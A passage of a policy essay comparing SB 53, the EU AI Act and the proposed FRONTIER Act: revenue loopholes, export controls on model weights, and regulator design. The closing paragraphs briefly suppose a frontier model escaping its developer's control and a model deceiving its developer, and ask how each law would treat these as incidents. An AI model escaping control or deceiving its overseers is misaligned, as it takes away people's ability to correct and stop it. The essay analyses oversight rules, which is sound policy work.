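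However, the American laws have a gap for companies with little revenue. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory co-founded by a former OpenAI chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. A company like this could train a frontier model and avoid SB 53's heavier duties, which depend on revenue. The FRONTIER Act lowers the revenue threshold to $50 million over three years but also requires the $1 billion in spending. A laboratory with no sales would not need a safety framework, an audit or a report on internal use, even though it would be using its model only internally. It would still have to report incidents and obey emergency orders. Requiring either revenue or spending, instead of both, would close the gap.

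Splitting the company is harder because both laws add affiliates' revenue together. Moving research into a subsidiary wouldn't help, but a contract with an independent laboratory might, if neither company controlled the other.

### Weights as a controlled export

Treating weights as an export would give the decision to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which already licenses exports of advanced chips. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the bureau issued a rule that would have required a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 or more operations. The sample assistant's model would have been well over that threshold. In May 2025 the new administration said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

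One advantage of export control is that the bureau is a stronger regulator than most. It has inspectors, criminal penalties and links to intelligence agencies, and it can refuse a transfer before it happens. Congress has also exempted most of its decisions from the judicial review provisions that the Supreme Court relied on in *Loper Bright*. A developer would therefore find it harder to challenge the bureau's reading of its powers, which also makes the bureau less accountable than most regulators.

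But the category covers only one of the feared harms well, which is a foreign government or criminal group getting a copy of the model. A customer in another country who sends questions to a server in Virginia doesn't receive the weights. A model that helps an American attack an American power grid never crosses a border. The 2025 rule also exempted published weights, following the general principle that public information isn't export-controlled. A developer could therefore avoid the licence by publishing the weights, which would make them available to the same foreign governments and criminal groups. Extending the control to publication would revive the dispute over encryption, this time over weights, which are probably less expressive than Bernstein's source code.

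The FRONTIER Act might also restrict the use of export controls. Its emergency power would be the only way any federal official, including the president, could limit a developer's use or release of a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That clause would probably still allow ordinary export licensing requirements on general security grounds, but it might bar an urgent order to stop a release, even one presented as an export control.

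### One regulator or several

The existing US agencies know their fields and already have staff and powers, but none of them has authority over a model before somebody builds it into something the agency regulates. If each agency tried to evaluate the same general model, they would compete for the same few specialists and might reach different conclusions.

A single regulator for developers would fill the gap if it had the means to do the work. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another essay on LessWrong, argues that a new Under Secretary would struggle to write the necessary rules within the bill's 180 days, and that Congress should use CAISI more. The essay seems right about the timetable, since CAISI already has people who test models. In the longer run, there is a case for keeping CAISI separate from the regulator, because developers have cooperated with CAISI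 voluntarily and might show it less if it could also punish them.

The bill also creates risks by having an office write the rules and private assessors check compliance. The developer chooses and pays its assessor. The Under Secretary can revoke an assessor's licence, and the bill requires independence from the AI industry, but an assessor that depends on a few very large customers will find it hard to tell one of them to stop. The bill requires a yearly study of this market. It also protects assessors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes one of the usual reasons for an auditor to be careful.

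With a single regulator, enforcement can also fail everywhere at once, through lack of money, pressure from the industry or a president who doesn't want the regulator to act. Making it an independent commission would help less than it once did, now that presidents can remove the heads of such bodies. State enforcement would partly protect against this failure, which is a reason to let state attorneys general sue under the federal statute and to let states set stricter duties than the federal ones.

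The best arrangement is probably one regulator for frontier developers and their models, with existing agencies in charge of applications. The aide to Cantwell suggested dividing the testing too, with national security agencies checking whether models help with nuclear or biological weapons and outside specialists checking whether AI agents deceive their operators. That makes sense because knowledge of weapons is mostly secret and held by a few agencies, whereas much of the expertise on deception is outside government. But one office still has to receive all the results and have the power to act on them.

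The present rules are far from that, as the escaped model from the start of this section shows. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The developer would have to report an escape that hurt nobody only if it met another part of the definition, for instance if the model had deceived the developer in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. In the EU, the AI Office would first face a dispute over whether the Act covers a model still in testing. The FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control as an incident, so the developer would have to tell the Under Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary of Commerce could then order the developer to stop using the model if the evidence pointed to a catastrophe and the model was still somewhere the developer could switch it off.
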